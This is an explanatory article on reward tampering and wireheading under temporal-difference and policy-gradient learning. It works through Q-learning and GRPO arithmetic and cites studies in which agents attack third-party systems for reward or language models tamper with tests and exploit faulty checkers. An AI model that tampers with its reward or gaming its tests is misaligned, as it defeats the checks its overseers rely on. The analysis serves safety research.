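# Does temporal-difference learning make sustained reward tampering unstable or self-reinforcing?

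## Reward, prediction error and the ways an agent can seize its reward

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods by which a program learns from experience how much future reward to expect. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores the results. Samuel's checkers player used the idea before Sutton (1988) proved, in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, that it converges in some special cases. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) notes that TD updates are now a core part of many deep reinforcement learning agents, including DQN, which learned to play Atari games, and its descendants.

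A TD learner compares the reward it got with the reward it expected and corrects its expectation by some fraction of the gap. When the gap closes, the correction is zero and learning stops. Suppose the agent gains control of the reward itself, say through a lever that delivers reward on every press. It soon comes to expect that reward, and the gap closes. The agent might then stop pressing and drift back to its task, look for a bigger reward to reopen the gap, or keep pressing. All three seem plausible, and choosing between them takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

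### The prediction error

A state is the situation the agent is in, an action is something it can do there, and a policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. After each action, the agent lands in a new state and receives an observed reward, r, which is the number that reaches the learner, even if its designers intended a different one. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted sum of future reward that the agent has learned to expect from it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later, so an endless stream of 1s adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

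The prediction error δ compares the old expectation for a state s with what happened next, where s′ is the state that follows:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The learner then moves its estimate part of the way towards the better one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here α is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that a single update closes. The target, r + γV(s′), includes the estimate V(s′), so the learner uses one estimate to improve another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and most of the field call this bootstrapping. It lets the learner update after a single step, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, whereas the older Monte Carlo approach needs a whole episode before it can correct anything.

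If V(s) = 2, V(s′) = 3, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and the agent receives a reward of 1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The error δ is 3.7 − 2 = 1.7, so V(s) rises to 2.17. If the same transition and reward repeat while V(s′) stays at 3, δ falls to 1.53, then to about 1.38, as V(s) approaches 3.7. When V(s) reaches 3.7, δ is zero even though the reward of 1 still arrives every time, because V(s) already includes it. If the reward then fails to arrive, δ is 0 + 2.7 − 3.7 = −1, and V(s) starts to fall.

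For a fixed policy and under suitable conditions, V converges to the true value with probability 1, but individual prediction errors can persist. If a reward arrives at random half the time, each delivery continues to produce a positive error and each omission a negative one, and only the average error goes to zero. A seized reward that is the same size every time has none of this noise, so it is about the clearest case of an error that does vanish.

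The rule so far only makes predictions, but three standard methods also use δ to choose actions. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) describes how they differ in the value estimates they use to compute δ. Q-learning keeps a separate value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s and computes δ using the highest action value available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes that action. SARSA also keeps a value for each action in each state, but computes δ using the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Actor-critic methods compute δ from state values (the critic) and use it to make the latest action more or less likely in future (the actor).

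These methods aim to maximize discounted observed reward, not δ, which they use to adjust their estimates or policy. The phrase "driven by surprise" fairly describes their learning, but it is misleading if applied to their behavior, because they keep acting when there is no error left. Once its errors have all gone to zero, a Q-learner still acts on its Q-values, and an actor-critic keeps following its current policy without changing it.

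### Tampering and gaming

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the reward computation lies outside the agent and beyond its control. Reward tampering occurs when this assumption fails and the agent influences the process that produces the observed reward instead of doing the task. Much of the literature calls this "wireheading", after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the observed reward from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind. It limits the term "tampering" to inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, excluding the mere "gaming" of a reward function.

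In the standard example of gaming, an agent in a boat race circles one spot to collect a stray reward over and over and never reaches the finish line. The reward code ran as written, and the flaw was in what the designers wrote. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) contrasts this with a cleaning robot that finds the memory address where its reward is stored and writes in the highest possible value. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) makes the same distinction within a single small gridworld, where an agent earns reward by relieving its internal "needs", and picking up a key relieves one of them. Metoyer calls it farming when the agent drops the key and picks it up again for more reward, and wireheading when it takes an action that sets all its needs to zero.

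Africa and Ting (2026) argue in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that a gamed reward needs a better specification, while a tampered one needs an architecture that keeps the agent away from its own reward signal. Even a carefully written reward function doesn't help if the agent can overwrite the reward it produces.

The terminology is inconsistent, though. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a subset of "reward hacking". Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use "reward hacking" for any policy change that raises the expected observed return while lowering the intended one, which covers both gaming and tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with exploitable bugs, and calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward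 and the rules of the environment jointly specify the task.

Everitt and colleagues run into the same ambiguity, because a list of states, actions and rewards is not enough to tell whether an agent has tampered. Someone must also specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions the designers were relying on. The learner has no access to this information. A reward of 1 enters δ in the same way whether it comes from finishing the task or from a doctored counter. So if tampering is especially stable or unstable under TD learning, the cause must be the stream of rewards it produces: how large and steady they are, and what the agent must do to keep them coming.

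The question now also applies outside gridworlds. *CheatBench* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that AI agents can now act on the environments that evaluate them. It cites a study by Qi and colleagues in which training on deliberately vulnerable environments produced agents that, in simulated evaluations, attacked third-party systems to get higher rewards.

### Where the agent can intervene

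Sensors pass information about the world to a reward function, which outputs a numerical reward. The learner adds the discounted value of the next state to this reward, then subtracts its prediction to get the prediction error. An agent might interfere at any of these steps.

An agent can seize its reward by tampering with the inputs to its reward function. In Opryshko and colleagues' tomato-watering gridworld, the agent should water tomatoes as they dry out, but there is also a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato. The reward function still counts watered tomatoes correctly, but from false information. Metoyer's reset action is also input tampering, since it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input but not the function itself. Majha and colleagues consider tampering a step further inside the agent, with its beliefs. If designers reward an agent for what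 it believes about the world, so that a cleaning robot gains nothing by closing its eyes, the agent may have a reason to edit its beliefs.

An agent can also seize its reward by changing the reward function. Everitt and colleagues built a gridworld in which the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two parameters, one for rocks and one for diamonds, set the reward per time step for each object in that area. Each parameter has its own floor tile, and standing on the tile flips the parameter between −1 and +1. The designers want the agent to collect only diamonds, but an agent that maximises observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

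The agent can also leave the reward function unchanged and replace its output. In one simulation that Majha and colleagues describe, stepping on a blue tile replaces the reward signal with the largest integer that the programming language can safely handle, roughly 10^16. Africa and Ting study a version that needs no hacking. Their language models write an answer and then grade it, and in one training condition the grade is the reward.

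The prediction error, δ, is the last point in the chain where an agent can interfere. Tampering at any earlier point leaves in place the subtraction that produces δ, so the learner can come to predict a doctored reward of any size, and δ then goes to zero. If the agent instead holds δ at 1 regardless of what it has learned, every visit adds α to its value estimate, and the estimate keeps rising.

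### A lever or a rewrite

Forms of tampering also differ in how long the effect of one act lasts. Repeated tampering increases observed reward only while the agent keeps performing the act. In the Box Moving gridworld of Opryshko and colleagues, the agent receives a spurious +5 whenever it presses a particular cell. Pressing that cell repeatedly maximises observed reward but drives the box away from where the designers want it.

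An agent can also use Metoyer's reset action repeatedly, but its total reward over an episode can never exceed 0.75. The three needs start at 0.5 each, and the reward for a step is the fall in the sum of their squares, which starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. A reset at the start of an episode brings the needs to zero and gives the full 0.75. A second reset straight afterwards gives nothing because the needs are already at zero. The needs grow back, but their growth counts as negative reward, so a later reset only restores what the growth has taken away. A lever that gives the same reward on every press has no such limit, so arguments about one do not automatically apply to the other.

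A one-time rewrite sets the reward to its maximum whatever the agent does afterwards. For example, after a single visit to the blue tile, every later reward is the maximum, which the simulation shows as a gold tile that follows the agent. Two other cases are easy to confuse with this. Opryshko and colleagues hid a button in a robot-arm task. It gives a reward of +50 once, after the arm has spent 15 consecutive frames in a small region, and leaves the reward process unchanged afterwards. The flipped parameters in the rocks-and-diamonds world do last, but the agent still gets reward only by pushing things into the goal area.

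For a learner, a lever differs from a rewrite in whether any action remains better than the others. For the lever case, Africa and Ting assume that tampering is always available and always gives a reward of 1, while task actions give at most some smaller reward, r_task. They prove that tampering now then beats doing the task now by at least 1 − r_task in discounted reward, for every discount factor below 1. After a full rewrite, task actions also give a reward of 1, so the margin is zero. Everitt and colleagues note the corresponding exception in their causal analysis of tampering incentives, where an agent gains nothing by tampering with a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward.

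### Four meanings of "stable"

Whether sustained tampering is "stable" could be any of four questions:

- Does the prediction error go to zero?
- Do the learned values stay finite?
- Does the behaviour persist, in the sense that the agent goes on tampering when nothing outside changes?
- Does the agent leave it at that, or does it escalate, seeking a larger signal, more frequent tampering or more control over the signal?

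The first answer does not settle the later ones, as a toy case shows. A Q-learner is in a single room with a lever that gives a reward of 1 per press and a job that gives 0.7 per shift, and both actions leave it in the same room. With γ = 0.9 and enough experience, it values the lever at 10. It values the job at 9.7, which is 0.7 now plus 0.9 × 10 for going back to the lever afterwards. Every prediction error δ is then zero, both values are finite, and the agent presses the lever whenever it picks the higher-valued action. The agent compares 10 with 9.7 to make that choice, so the absence of prediction error does not affect the choice.

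If γ is 1, future rewards are not discounted, and each press gives δ = 1 + V − V = 1. The error therefore never shrinks, and the value grows without limit. Two of the four answers change, but the agent still presses the lever as before.

Suppose γ is again 0.9, but the agent has a switch instead of the lever, and throwing it makes every activity give a reward of 1. The errors go to zero and the values settle at 10, as they did with the lever. But the job now has a value of 10 too, so the agent's values don't favor any activity over another.

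Adding a second lever to the earlier example, with a reward of 2 and a starting estimate of zero, shows when an agent will escalate. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate never presses the second lever. An agent that sometimes acts at random will occasionally press it, and each press moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. With α = 0.1, the estimate passes 10 on the 23rd press. From then on the agent prefers the second lever, whose estimated value keeps rising towards 20. The agent switched because it explored and a larger reward was available, not because of any error on the first lever, which was zero throughout.

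None of this settles whether the agent feels satisfied, or feels anything. A δ of zero means only that the prediction matched its target. Metoyer's "satisfaction signal" refers to a fall in three stored numbers. "Habituation" is similarly ambiguous, because people use it for a shrinking prediction error, a shrinking reward and a fading feeling that someone reports. Anyone with access to the program can check the error and the reward, but a TD update contains no term for the feeling.

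## What a value-based learner does with a steady tampered reward

A value-based learner chooses actions by comparing their learned values, so its response to a tampered reward depends on what those values become. Suppose an agent in a single room can do a task that gives a reward of 1 per shift or press a lever that gives 10 per press. Both actions leave it in the same room, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the learning rate α is 0.1. The agent has already learned the task's value, which is 10 if it works forever. It has never pressed the lever, so the lever's value starts at 0.

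### The error shrinks while the value climbs

Suppose the agent starts pressing and keeps pressing. The value of what follows each press is then the lever's own value, Q, and the prediction error is

δ = 10 + 0.9Q − Q = 10 − 0.1Q

The first press gives an error of 10 and raises Q by a tenth of that, to 1. The second gives an error of 9.9. Every update adds 0.1δ to Q, which takes 0.01δ off the next error, so each error is 99% of the one before. After n presses:

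δ = 10 × 0.99ⁿ

Q = 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Presses so far | Prediction error | Value of the lever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 8.95 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 3.66 | 63.4 |
| 200 | 1.34 | 86.6 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 99.3 |

The lever's value passes the task's value of 10 on the 11th press, when the error has barely changed. In a Q-learner, it passes 10 on the eighth press, because the learner uses the task's 10 as the value of the next state until the lever's value is higher. After that, the lever's value follows the same curve, about three presses ahead.

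The error falls by only 1% per press, even though each update closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and its target, because the target rises with the estimate. In general, each press multiplies the error by 1 − α(1 − γ), so a learner that discounts future reward less takes longer to converge. With γ = 0.99, the lever's value approaches 1,000, and the error takes about ten times as many presses to shrink by the same proportion.

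After 500 presses, the agent has almost nothing left to learn about the lever and values it at almost ten times a lifetime of work. The prediction error shrinks as the lever's learned value rises, so a shrinking error means the agent is more drawn to the lever, not less.

### Disturbing the fixed point

At Q = 100, the updates no longer change Q, so 100 is a fixed point. Whether the agent stays there depends on the other actions available to it.

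Working one shift and then returning to the lever is worth 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91, far more than the 10 for working forever but less than the 100 for staying at the lever. Staying is worth 9 more, which is the lever's reward minus the task's. The discount factor drops out because both choices lead back to the same room, much as in Africa and Ting's proof about tampering that is always available.

The farther the task is from the lever, the more reward it must give to draw the agent away. If the task is three unrewarded steps away, the agent misses seven presses by walking there, working a single shift and walking back, so the shift would have to give a reward of about 72. Moving the agent away from the lever does little to stop it from returning. An agent at its workplace would walk up to 21 unrewarded steps to get back, because the lever's discounted value at that distance is 100 × 0.9²¹, or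 about 10.9, still more than staying at work is worth.

Suppose the lever's reward is then cut to 5. The next press gives an error of 5 + 90 − 100 = −5, and the lever's value starts to fall towards 50. After 20 presses it drops below the 91 that an exploring agent has stored for a shift, so the agent works some shifts. But the 91 was based on returning to a lever worth 100, and each shift now lowers it. With a little exploration, the values settle at 50 for the lever and 46 for a shift, and the agent goes back to the lever. The tampering would end for good only if the cut took the lever's reward below the task's.

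Raising the reward to 11 gives an error of +1 instead, and the value climbs towards 110. If a second lever paying 11 appears next to the first, pressing it once and then returning to the old lever is worth 101, compared with 100 for staying with the old lever, so the agent will prefer the new lever once it has learned its value. Starting from 0, the new lever's estimate passes 100 on the 44th press. An agent that acts at random 10% of the time, with three actions to choose from, presses the new lever about once in 30 steps, so the switch comes after some 1,300 steps. As in the earlier example with two levers, the agent escalates because a higher reward is available, not because it is bored with the old one.

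However, the agent will escalate only if the better lever's reward makes up for the unrewarded steps needed to set it up. With one such step, the new reward must exceed 10/0.9 = 11.1, and with ten it must exceed 28.7. An agent whose reward is already at the maximum has no larger reward to seek, although a planning agent may still have reasons to guard the one it has.

### When the lever goes dead

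If the lever stops giving reward, the first unrewarded press produces an error of 0 + 90 − 100 = −10. Each unrewarded press lowers the lever's value by 1%, so after n presses the value is 100 × 0.99ⁿ. Psychologists call this extinction.

How quickly the behaviour changes depends on the agent's stored value for the task. If the agent has not done the task since it found the lever, that value is still 10. The agent then keeps pressing the lever, for no reward, until the 230th press brings the lever's stored value below 10.

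An agent that has tried the task since finding the lever has a stored value of 91 for a shift of work, so it goes to work after only ten dead presses. But each shift lowers the value of working, which soon falls below the lever's again, so the agent alternates between the two as both values fall. A greedy agent makes the same 230 dead presses before it quits the lever for good, but works about 890 shifts in between. The number of presses is the same because each one lowers the lever's value by 1%, and that value must fall below 10 in either case.

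The time a lever keeps its lead grows far more slowly than the size of its old reward. A lever that used to give a reward of 10¹⁶, about the size of the doctored reward in the blue-tile simulation, would keep its lead for roughly 3,670 unrewarded presses, which is 16 times as long for a reward a million billion times as large.

An improvement in the task is harder for the agent to detect than a failure of the lever. Suppose the lever still gives a reward of 10 and the designers raise the task's reward to 12. A shift followed by a return to the lever is now worth 102, but the agent can learn this only by working, so a purely greedy agent never learns it. An agent that acts at random 10% of the time, with two actions to choose from, works about one step in 20. It needs 17 shifts to change its preference, which takes about 340 steps.

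### After a one-time rewrite

If the lever is instead a switch that gives every later action a reward of 10, the value of every action converges to 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100. The learner therefore ends up indifferent among its actions, including tampering, as with the switch in the earlier example.

This indifference holds only in the limit. Suppose that when the rewrite happened, the agent was doing its job, which it valued at 10, and it valued idling at 0. If it is greedy, it keeps doing the job, whose estimate rises to 100 while idling's stays at 0. If it idles one step in 20, both estimates rise, but the job's rises faster because it is updated far more often. After 1,000 steps the job's estimate is 99.99 and idling's is about 99. The agent still picks the job, but by a margin that shrinks towards zero. It would look diligent to an observer, but the smallest extra reward for something else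 would eventually draw it away.

In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tested this kind of rewrite on a planning agent, which predicts the consequences of its actions from a model of the world and does not use TD updates. The agent searches a maze for a reward dispenser until a self-modification tile comes within its six-step planning horizon, then heads straight for the tile. Afterwards it has no incentive to do anything useful because, in Aslanides's words, "every action is bliss".

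Another agent in the same thesis does lose interest when it has nothing left to learn, because its reward is information, meaning how much each observation changes its beliefs about the maze. In one version, the only thing it doesn't know is where the dispenser is. Once it finds the dispenser, every action has zero value, and it wanders because the program breaks ties at random. The lever-presser has no such reason to lose interest, because its reward is still 10.

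In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that once an agent finds an easy way to get high reward by hacking its reward function, "it won't be inclined to stop". They gave no derivation and were mainly concerned about agents that operate over long timescales. The algebra supports their claim for a lever that keeps giving more reward than any available alternative, provided the learner has pressed it often enough to know this. It doesn't support the claim for a full rewrite of the reward function, after which the agent has no reason to stop tampering but also no reason to tamper again.

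### What the convergence theorems require

The lever example has one state, two actions and no randomness. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning reaches the correct values far more generally, with probability 1, under these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states and actions, and the average reward for an action depends only on the state and the action.
- Rewards are bounded: there is some number that no reward exceeds in size.
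- The learner keeps a look-up table, with a separate entry for each action in each state.
- It tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number.
- The discount factor is below 1, or the process is certain to end eventually.

None of these conditions concerns where the reward comes from, so a tampered reward of a fixed size can meet them too. *Reinforcement Learning* adds, in a 2026 restatement of the theorem, that the correct values are the only fixed point. So in the lever room, an agent that keeps trying both actions can't settle into a second equilibrium in which it prefers the task, whatever values it starts with.

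The fixed α of 0.1 breaks the condition on learning rates, because the sum of the squared rates is infinite. This does no harm when the lever's reward is steady. If the lever paid 0 or 20 at random, with the same average of 10, the value estimate of an agent that only pressed would fluctuate around 100 with a standard deviation of about 7. That is not much less than the gap of 9 between the lever and a shift, so an agent free to choose would sometimes return to work for a while. *Final Iteration Convergence Bound of Q-Learning* (2022) analyses the constant-rate case, again with bounded rewards, but assumes that the learner draws its experiences independently rather than from one continuous run.

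Learning can be very slow even with learning rates that meet the condition. If α is 1/n on the nth press, the gap between the lever's value and 100 shrinks in proportion to n to the power −0.1, so halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many presses. An agent that is proven to settle in the limit may therefore never get close in practice.

### Exploration that never ends

An agent can try everything infinitely often by acting at random with some fixed probability ε and otherwise taking the action it rates highest. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) relies on this property for the problems it studies, in which the agent can reach every state from its starting point. Under this rule, the agent's behaviour never becomes fully consistent. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent in the lever room spends an average of one step in 20 on the task forever, however well it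 knows the lever.

Whether exploration changes the values depends on the algorithm. Q-learning's estimates don't account for future exploration, so they stay at 100 for the lever and 91 for a shift. SARSA's estimates reflect what the agent actually does next, including the occasional shift, so they settle at about 96 and 87. The lever's value is 9 higher in both cases, so the agent still favors it.

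Exploration can reverse the choice when a route passes a costly action. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a three-state example, also with γ = 0.9, in which one route is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9 to an agent that never explores. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, the values become 58.6 and 58.8, so the second route is now better, because the first passes a costly action that the agent sometimes takes while exploring. For the same reason, a SARSA learner could avoid a lever next to a hazard, while a Q-learner would head for it.

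Singh and colleagues also prove that SARSA converges to the best policy if exploration fades slowly enough, for example if the chance of a random action is proportional to 1/n on the nth visit to a state. Such an agent ends up pressing the lever practically all the time. It also adapts more and more slowly, so it would take ever longer to discover that the designers had improved the task. Permanent exploration keeps the agent adaptable, but those regular shifts continue.

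### Clipped and unbounded rewards

Designers can limit the lever's reward by clipping, which replaces any reward above a ceiling with the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1, the lever and the task both give a reward of 1 per step and have a value of 10, so the agent is indifferent between them, as it is after a rewrite. A second lever that gives 11 is also clipped to 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. But clipping doesn't make the agent prefer the task, and even the tie depends on the task giving the full 1 on every step. If the task gives 1 only on every fifth step, working forever has a value of about 1.6 at the start of each round, compared with 10 for the lever.

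Amodei and colleagues anticipated this weakness, arguing that a cap can rule out strategies with extreme rewards but can't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. They add that designers might need to cap total reward instead of reward per step. A cap also has no effect if the agent changes the number after the clipping step, because the agent then receives whatever value it writes.

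The opposite case is a reward that grows without limit. Suppose the lever pays 10 on the first press, 11 on the second, 12 on the third and so on. The same update rule now gives

δ = 100 − 90 × 0.99ⁿ

The error starts at 10 as before, but it rises to 100 and stays there. The learner's value keeps rising by about 10 per press and never catches up with the reward. Two of Watkins and Dayan's conditions for convergence fail, since the reward has no bound and the same action in the same room gives a different reward each time. The agent still has even more reason to press.

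On a real computer, the reward can't exceed the largest number the program can handle. Once the lever's reward reaches that limit and stays there, it is steady again, and the value settles at ten times the limit.

### When the values share weights

A look-up table is practical only for small problems. Larger systems use function approximation, which computes all values from a shared set of weights, so an update to one value changes others. This can make values diverge even when the agent cannot tamper with its reward.

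Suppose a learner uses a single weight w to compute the values of two states as w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and neither gives a reward, so the correct value of both is 0. If w starts at 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, a move from the first state to the second gives an error of 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises w to 10.8. This also raises the second state's value to 21.6, so the next error is 8.64. Each repetition of this move multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 repetitions w is about 22,000.

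This happens only if the learner keeps updating on the first move and never on the second. When it also learns from the end of the episode, where the predicted return does not arrive, each full pass multiplies w by about 0.65 and the estimate goes to zero. The runaway growth requires function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data (experience that does not match the behaviour the agent is learning about), a combination known as the deadly triad. Growing values and growing errors are therefore not evidence that an agent has found a self-reinforcing way to tamper.

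Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning of a fixed policy converges if the values are linear in the weights and the learner updates along one continuous run of that policy. The proof also requires suitable learning rates and features that don't duplicate one another. Even then, with one-step updates and γ = 0.9, the error in the final values can be up to ten times that of the best approximation the weights allow. They also give examples in which the estimates diverge, one that samples states differently and one that uses a somewhat contrived nonlinear approximator.

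That theorem covers only prediction, and researchers long believed that Q-learning with linear approximation could diverge. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) builds on a 2024 result by Meyn to show that the average squared size of the weights approaches a bounded range. The result requires an agent that gives every action some probability and otherwise chooses by a smooth rule that adjusts to the size of the weights. The two-state runaway can't arise under these conditions, because the agent keeps encountering the second move.

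This proof does not cover neural networks, but designers can reduce the risk. In a lecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Hanna treats each part of the triad as a matter of degree. Designers can bootstrap less by counting several real rewards before using an estimate, or by taking that estimate from a separate target network. In larger networks, each update affects unrelated states less, and how far the data are off-policy depends on which stored experiences are replayed.

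Even in the linear case, the guarantee that values stay bounded is weaker than the guarantee for tables. Liu and colleagues' bound depends partly on the largest reward, so a reward of 10¹⁶ can leave the weights finite but enormous. The bound also doesn't ensure that the learner ranks its actions correctly. An agent with shared weights might keep pulling a lever that yields less reward than the task, or abandon one that yields more.

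## What a policy-gradient learner does when every outcome earns the maximum

A Q-learner keeps pressing its lever because its stored values favor the lever, 100 to 91. Most language models trained by reinforcement learning store no such values for their outputs. Training changes the probability of each output directly, and it reinforces an output only if its reward exceeds a baseline. Once every output earns the maximum reward, no output can exceed the baseline, so training reinforces none of them.

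### Rewards measured against a baseline

A policy-gradient method adjusts the weights θ of the policy in the direction that raises expected reward. After the policy produces output a in response to prompt s and receives reward r, the update is

Δθ = η (r − b) ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of that output, η is the step size, and ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that makes the output more likely. The baseline b is the reward the learner expected, and r − b is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

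Subtracting the baseline makes updates less noisy without changing their average. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if every output had the same advantage, the pushes towards all of them would cancel out on average.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method. It learns a value function as a baseline and computes advantages from the rewards and that function's predictions. For a language model, the value function is typically a second network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to avoid training this second network. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It is not a TD method because it learns no value function, but as in PPO, a reward equal to the baseline has no effect on the policy.

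### A group of eight

Suppose GRPO samples eight outputs for a coding task, and all eight tamper with the tests and score 1. GRPO computes each output's advantage by subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation, which here gives 0/0. According to *ExTra* (2026), standard GRPO sets the advantages to 0 in this case. The version in *OR Else* (2026) gets the same result by putting a floor under the standard deviation. Because every advantage is 0, GRPO doesn't reinforce any of the eight outputs.

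Suppose one of the eight outputs is an honest attempt that fails and scores 0. The mean falls to 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the seven tampered outputs each get an advantage of about +0.38 and the honest one gets −2.65. In general, if a share p of outputs scores 1 and the rest score 0, their advantages are √((1−p)/p) and −√(p/(1−p)), respectively (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*).

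| Tampered outputs (score 1) | Honest outputs (score 0) | Advantage of tampering | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none sampled |

Reinforcement stops when every output earns the maximum reward, and resumes as soon as one deviates and scores less. The exact advantages depend on the GRPO variant. Dr. GRPO, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the outputs that still earn the maximum get an advantage of +0.125 and the one that deviates gets −0.875.

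This correction is rare when the policy tampers almost every time. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of N outputs contains both scores as 1 − (1−p)^N − p^N, where p is the probability of one of them. For groups of eight, that chance is 0.8% if the policy tampers 99.9% of the time, 7.7% at 99% and 57% at 90%. Training therefore does little to stop a policy from drifting slightly away from full tampering, but corrects it more often the further it drifts.

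PPO also loses its learning signal if every output scores 1, because its value function learns to predict 1 and the advantages go to zero. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes as the standard deviation of its rewards approaches zero, under both PPO and the plain policy gradient. The result holds whether the rewards are high or low, which is why they warn that reinforcement learning struggles to reverse a behaviour the model already has.

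Saturated groups are common. In *No Prompt Left Behind* (2025), Le, Jeon and colleagues found that prompts whose outputs all scored the same made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch. Such groups also form around exploits. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of outputs that exploited a faulty checker from 56.2% to 97.8%.

Most of these papers study right and wrong answers, not tampering. Applying their results to tampering, here and below, is an inference based on the fact that this update, like a TD update, receives only the score.

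### When honest work also pays

If an honest output scores 1 in a group of tampered outputs that also score 1, every output gets an advantage of 0. Dymetman (2026) notes more generally, in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, that expected reward is the same for all policies whose outputs always score 1. A plain policy gradient therefore favors none of them. The Q-learner also becomes indifferent after a one-time rewrite, but that takes time, whereas the policy gradient loses its signal as soon as all outputs score the same.

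*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) covers the cases between these extremes by modeling GRPO as a competition between good and bad outputs when the checker makes mistakes. The outcome depends on J, the chance that a good output is rewarded minus the chance that a bad one is. Good outputs take over if J is positive, bad outputs take over if it is negative, and the policy only drifts if it is zero. If honest attempts pass 70% of the time and tampered ones always pass, J is −0.3 and tampering takes over. After a full rewrite, J is 0, so the policy only drifts.

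They tested the prediction by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems with deliberately corrupted scores. Its accuracy started at about 12.8% and rose to 20.8% with error-free scores and 13.4% at J = 0, but fell to 0.16% at J = −0.1. Because the corruption was random, the experiment supports their model of competing outputs but doesn't show that a language model would find an exploit. In their model of competing outputs, an output type with zero probability can never appear, so GRPO can only amplify tampering that the policy already produces occasionally.

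### A larger reward, or none

Saturation ends if the policy can reach a larger reward. If seven tampered outputs score 1 and an eighth scores 2, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the eighth scored 1.001 or 10¹⁶, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. GRPO can therefore escalate towards a tiny improvement as readily as a huge one, unless there is a floor on the standard deviation. With a floor of 0.01, an output that scores 1.001 gets only about +0.09.

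Dividing by the standard deviation moderates the effect of very large rewards. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that GRPO exploited flawed rewards more slowly than RLOO, which subtracts a group baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and attributed this to GRPO diluting extreme rewards. In either case, like the Q-learner with a second lever, the policy escalates only after it has sampled something with a higher reward.

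PPO and GRPO differ more when an exploit stops working. If the designers fix the tests so that tampering scores 0 and honest work scores 1, PPO's value function still predicts 1, so each tampered output gets an advantage of about −1 and immediately becomes less likely. In GRPO, a group of eight tampered outputs now scores all 0s, which again gives eight advantages of 0. The policy doesn't change until a group includes an honest output, which gets an advantage of +2.65. At 99% tampering, only about one group in 13 includes one, so a GRPO learner can keep tampering for some time after the reward has disappeared.

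### The pull of the original model

Many training runs subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities are from the reference model's. *ExTra* notes that when all rewards in a group are equal, this penalty is the only part of the GRPO objective that still has a gradient.

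*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows this in a model trained on 190 maths problems, each of which it had previously answered correctly in all 512 attempts or incorrectly in all 512. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates, although its coefficient β was only 0.001.

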